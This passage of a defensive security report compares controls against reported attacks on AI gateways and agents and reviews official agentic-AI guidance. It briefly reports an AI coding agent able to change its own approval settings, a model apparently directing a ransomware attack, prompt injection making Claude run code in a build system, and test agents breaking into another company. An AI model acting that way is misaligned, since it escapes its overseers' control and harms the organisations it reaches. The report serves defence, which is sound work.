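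Human approval adds a check before actions that are damaging or hard to reverse. The Australian centre and its partners recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. The agent must also be unable to change the approval settings, because GitHub Copilot was once able to change its own. Approval slows the work, and people who receive dozens of requests a day are likely to start accepting them without reading. Approval also fails if an attacker can give it. For LiteLLM's October release, the attacker gave the required approval with a second engineer's stolen token.

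Operators can detect attacks by monitoring for behaviour that is unusual for the software. A model gateway rarely needs to start a command shell, so a new shell is worth an alert whichever flaw caused it. Sysdig recommends rules that detect shells, reads of password files and connections to services that attackers use to confirm that their commands ran. Sysdig and Wiz both sell this kind of monitoring, but their argument for it is sound because the rules don't depend on knowing about the flaw beforehand.

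False alarms are the main drawback of monitoring AI software for suspicious commands. LiteLLM legitimately starts some MCP servers by running a command, and Node-RED can run commands as part of a workflow, so operators have to record which commands are normal for each installation. Decoy credentials produce fewer false alarms, since no legitimate program should use them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended them in November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

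### The controls against six attacks

The two tables show how each control might have affected publicly reported attacks. "Prevented" means that the attack would probably have failed, "limited" that it would have done less harm, and "revealed" that the owner could have noticed it. These are judgements based on published accounts, and they assume that the control worked as intended.

| Control | Langflow decoys, March 2026 | LiteLLM server that Microsoft investigated | Stolen key supplied to Jet Night |
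|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Limited: an owner would have known which server to close | Limited: the owner could have found both LiteLLM and Starlette | Limited: staff could have replaced the key sooner |
| No open access | Prevented: strangers could not have sent a workflow | Prevented, if Microsoft is right about the way in | No effect: the thief called the provider directly |
| Limited keys and caps | Limited: copied keys would have bought little | Limited: keys would have lost value, but not the database | Limited: charges would have stopped at the cap |
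| Restricted outbound traffic | Limited: secrets could not have reached the attacker's server | Limited: the miner could not have reported its work | No effect: the calls came from elsewhere |
| Isolation | Limited: the code could have reached less | Limited: the gateway's own keys would still have been exposed | No effect |
| Delayed packages | No effect on the attack, and a slower fix | No effect on the attack, and a slower fix | No effect |
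| Narrow tools and approval | No effect: the attacker needed no agent | No effect: the intruder needed no agent | No effect |
| Detection | Revealed: the server ran unusual commands | Revealed: the gateway started a miner | Revealed: calls rose suddenly |

The second table includes JADEPUFFER, the ransomware attack in which a model probably chose the steps. The October column is written from the point of view of LiteLLM's users, and the Cline column from that of Cline's developers.

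| Control | JADEPUFFER | LiteLLM release, October 2026 | Cline, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Limited: the owner could have found the old Langflow version | Limited: users could have found affected machines faster | Limited: staff could have found the token they left active |
| No open access | Prevented: both servers were open to the internet | No effect: users downloaded the release themselves | No effect: strangers have to be able to report bugs |
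| Limited keys and caps | Limited: a weaker database account could not have deleted everything | Limited: hour-long credentials would have expired before the test | Prevented, if the publishing token had expired after each release |
| Restricted outbound traffic | Limited: Langflow could not have contacted the attacker | Limited: data could not have gone to an unapproved domain | Limited, unless an approved site carried the token out |
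| Isolation | Limited: Langflow could not have reached the file store | Limited: the malware would have found fewer secrets | Prevented: the bug-sorting job could not have reached the token |
| Delayed packages | No effect: the fix was more than a year old | Prevented: a day is longer than the release was available | No effect for Cline, but a day's delay would have protected its users |
| Narrow tools and approval | No effect: the victim's software contained no deceived agent | No effect: the malware needed no agent | Prevented: Claude could have labelled reports without running code |
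| Detection | Revealed: the server ran unusual commands | Revealed: Python contacted a new domain at startup | Revealed: a sorting job ran unfamiliar code |

Closing open access would have prevented three of the six attacks and had no effect on the other three. Limits on credentials would have helped in all six, though a spending cap would not have helped Cline, whose token was used to publish software. Restricting agents' permissions and requiring approval for their actions mattered in only one attack. An organisation whose agents read text from strangers should still treat these two controls as urgent, because the others do little to stop an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have.

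### Where the controls conflict

Waiting before installing a package is dangerous when the package contains an urgent fix. Attackers reached Sysdig's Langflow decoys within a day, so an operator who always waited seven days would have stayed exposed for another six, even if a fixed version had been available from the start.

A workable rule is to delay routine updates unless an advisory reports a flaw in the installed version. Before installing an update, staff can check that its build record lists the project's real repository. LiteLLM's October image would have failed this check. Staff should not rely on the announcement alone, because an attacker who controls a project's account, as LiteLLM's attacker did, could also publish a false advisory. If the check takes a few hours, the operator can keep the server off the internet in the meantime.

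The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend recording an agent's prompts, tool calls and actions, and investigators need these records to recognise a prompt injection. But the records can also contain secrets, such as the GitHub tokens that LiteLLM found in some of Claude Code's responses. Operators should remove recognisable keys before storing the records. Because automatic removal misses some secrets, operators should also restrict who can read the records and protect them as they would a password store.

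A gateway lets an organisation limit and revoke access in one place, but it also puts every provider key on one machine. For a large organisation, the control is probably worth the risk if the gateway is private and well monitored. A team with one application and one provider gains little from running a gateway.

Waiting for approval can delay the response to an attack. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour, according to Help Net Security. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that approval chains are among the hardest problems to fix. Operators can agree beforehand which measures staff or software may take immediately. Cutting a gateway's outbound traffic is a good candidate because it is easy to reverse, unlike deleting a server.

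### A gateway on the exploited list

Suppose a company runs LiteLLM as an internet-facing gateway that holds keys for five model providers, and CISA lists a flaw in the company's version. Even if nobody has noticed anything unusual, the company has to act as though someone may have got in, because attackers often start exploiting a flaw before it is listed.

**The first hour** is for stopping access and saving evidence:

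1. A person with authority to do so blocks the gateway's inbound and outbound traffic at a firewall outside the machine, where an intruder on the gateway cannot undo it. The company's AI applications stop working. The machine stays switched on.
2. One colleague copies the machine's memory, then its disk, its database and its logs, and stores the copies elsewhere.
3. Another colleague revokes the five provider keys from a different computer, starting with any that can create users or further keys. This changes nothing on the gateway, so it need not wait for the copying to finish.

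A company has to save evidence before it installs an update, because updating restarts the program and often replaces its container. That would erase anything that exists only in memory, like the miner on Wiz's decoys, and the company would have to guess which other systems the intruder had reached.

The provider keys need replacing even if the update works, because the update only closes the way into the gateway. Anyone who has copied a key can use it from any computer until the provider stops accepting it. Help Net Security reports that Ilyas Makari, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, gave the same advice to users of LiteLLM's October release.

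**By the end of the day** the company can build a new gateway on a clean machine, using a version that fixes the listed flaw and any others it knows about. It puts this server behind a login on a private network before creating five new provider keys, each with a spending limit, and entering them there. It must not enter them on the old machine, where an intruder could capture them, as happened with RAGFlow. The company also replaces the master key, the virtual keys, the database password and the credentials of every connected tool.

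If one service cannot wait for the new gateway, staff can give it a temporary key of its own with a low limit. This restores the service but gives staff another key to track and remove.

Meanwhile, investigators look for unfamiliar users and scheduled tasks, settings for unknown MCP servers, and calls that the company's applications did not make. The search has to go back to the day the vulnerable version went online, which may be months before CISA listed the flaw. They also check each provider account for new users and keys that an intruder may have left to get back in.

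**Over the first week**, the company moves on to investigating the systems the gateway could reach, such as a code repository or customer database. Prompts may have contained personal data, so lawyers need to work out early whether the company must notify anyone. The company also looks for other copies of LiteLLM and works out why this one was reachable from the internet.

Even if investigators find no sign of an intruder, the company should not restore the old keys, because the logs may cover only two weeks of a three-month exposure. Replacing five keys takes a few hours of work and some downtime, which is far less harmful than restoring one that was stolen.

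CISA's recent advice supports several parts of this plan. According to MeriTalk, the agency tells organisations to name the people authorised to contain an attack, rehearse the response and make sure that staff can preserve evidence quickly. It also recommends keeping logs on a separate, tamper-resistant platform. A separate copy of the logs might have preserved the workflow records that LiteLLM's October attacker deleted.

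### What the official advice is based on

Some of the advice from the NCSC and CISA concerns attackers who use AI agents, and the rest concerns organisations that run their own agents. The advice about attackers is better supported by observed attacks.

In its alert of 30 November, which draws on incidents it had handled, CISA tells organisations to reduce what outsiders can reach, fix dangerous flaws first, limit privileges and divide their networks. The NCSC's plan of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, has a similar emphasis and adds limits on how many requests one account or token may make. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC sees these attacks as relying more on leaked passwords and configuration mistakes than on known flaws. However, attacks on AI software have also used known flaws. JADEPUFFER's agent and those that Amazon watched used a Langflow flaw from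 2025, so operators need both updates and access controls.

The NCSC's broader incident data is consistent with this. Among large organisations in its annual report, 88% of incidents began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote service, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The figure covers all kinds of incident, so it does not show how attackers enter AI systems in particular.

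The joint guidance that the Australian centre published in May 2026 relies more on reasoning, and all its scenarios are hypothetical. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider whether a simpler solution would do. In one scenario, a procurement agent has access to finance systems and e-mail, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool inherits the agent's power to approve payments. The danger is clear even without a real case, but part of the scenario does have a real counterpart. LiteLLM's October attacker also found an experimental agent platform with a token for every repository.

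Other recommendations in the joint guidance have less support. It suggests scoring agents by reputation, requiring several agents to agree before acting, and using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. A second model might catch an injection that the first missed, but it reads the same text, so the same injection could work on it too. These measures may add some protection but should not replace a firm limit on the agent's tools. The guidance also recommends limiting agents' use of resources but does not mention a spending cap, although the bills from stolen keys are among the best-documented losses.

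The NCSC based its interim advice of 20 August on a third kind of evidence, incidents in which AI systems took actions that nobody had authorised. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, an organisation should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs, then restrict its network, computing environment and credentials to match. The four levels of network restriction range from open access to no outside connection, where the model runs locally. The NCSC suggests trying autonomous agents during office hours, when people are present to intervene. It also wants operators to be able to "pull the plug", which may require cutting an agent off from the network and its model as well as stopping the program.

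One of its suggestions is that a proxy should add credentials to an agent's requests, so that the agent never sees them. A prompt injection then couldn't make the agent reveal a password, though it could still make the agent misuse its access. The proxy would also store keys, so attackers would have the same reasons to target it as they have to target a model gateway.

### OWASP's list for agents

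OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, published a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) links several entries to named incidents, but those incidents are very different kinds of evidence.

| OWASP entry | Relevant case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak, OWASP's example | Researchers demonstrated the theft, with no known victim |
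| Tool misuse and exploitation | Amazon Q, OWASP's example | Destructive instructions reached users, but Amazon said they could not run |
| Identity and privilege abuse | LiteLLM's agent platform, October 2026 | An attacker took a token that controlled every repository |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | postmark-mcp | A malicious tool secretly copied e-mails |
| Unexpected code execution | Cline | An outsider probably made Claude run code in the build system |
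| Rogue agents | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Agents broke into another company during a test |

The full list, which Giskard (2025) reproduces, also includes memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and exploitation of people's trust in agents. None of the attacks on Langflow, LiteLLM, Cline or Nx clearly illustrates any of these four risks. Some may occur without an attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* mentions systems that collapsed after false information from one agent spread through a workflow. Operators of several cooperating agents have good reason to plan for such failures, which are less of a concern for a company with one chatbot.

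OWASP's main principle is "least agency", which Aikido explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. This goes further than least privilege. An assistant may need permission to send e-mails, for example, but the operator can still make it show each message to a person first. The NCSC similarly advises settling the level of autonomy before choosing controls.

OWASP's list focuses on risks specific to agents, so it is a poor starting point for someone with an exposed model gateway. An operator should first deal with missing logins and functions that run a caller's code, then use the list to examine what each agent can do with its remaining access.
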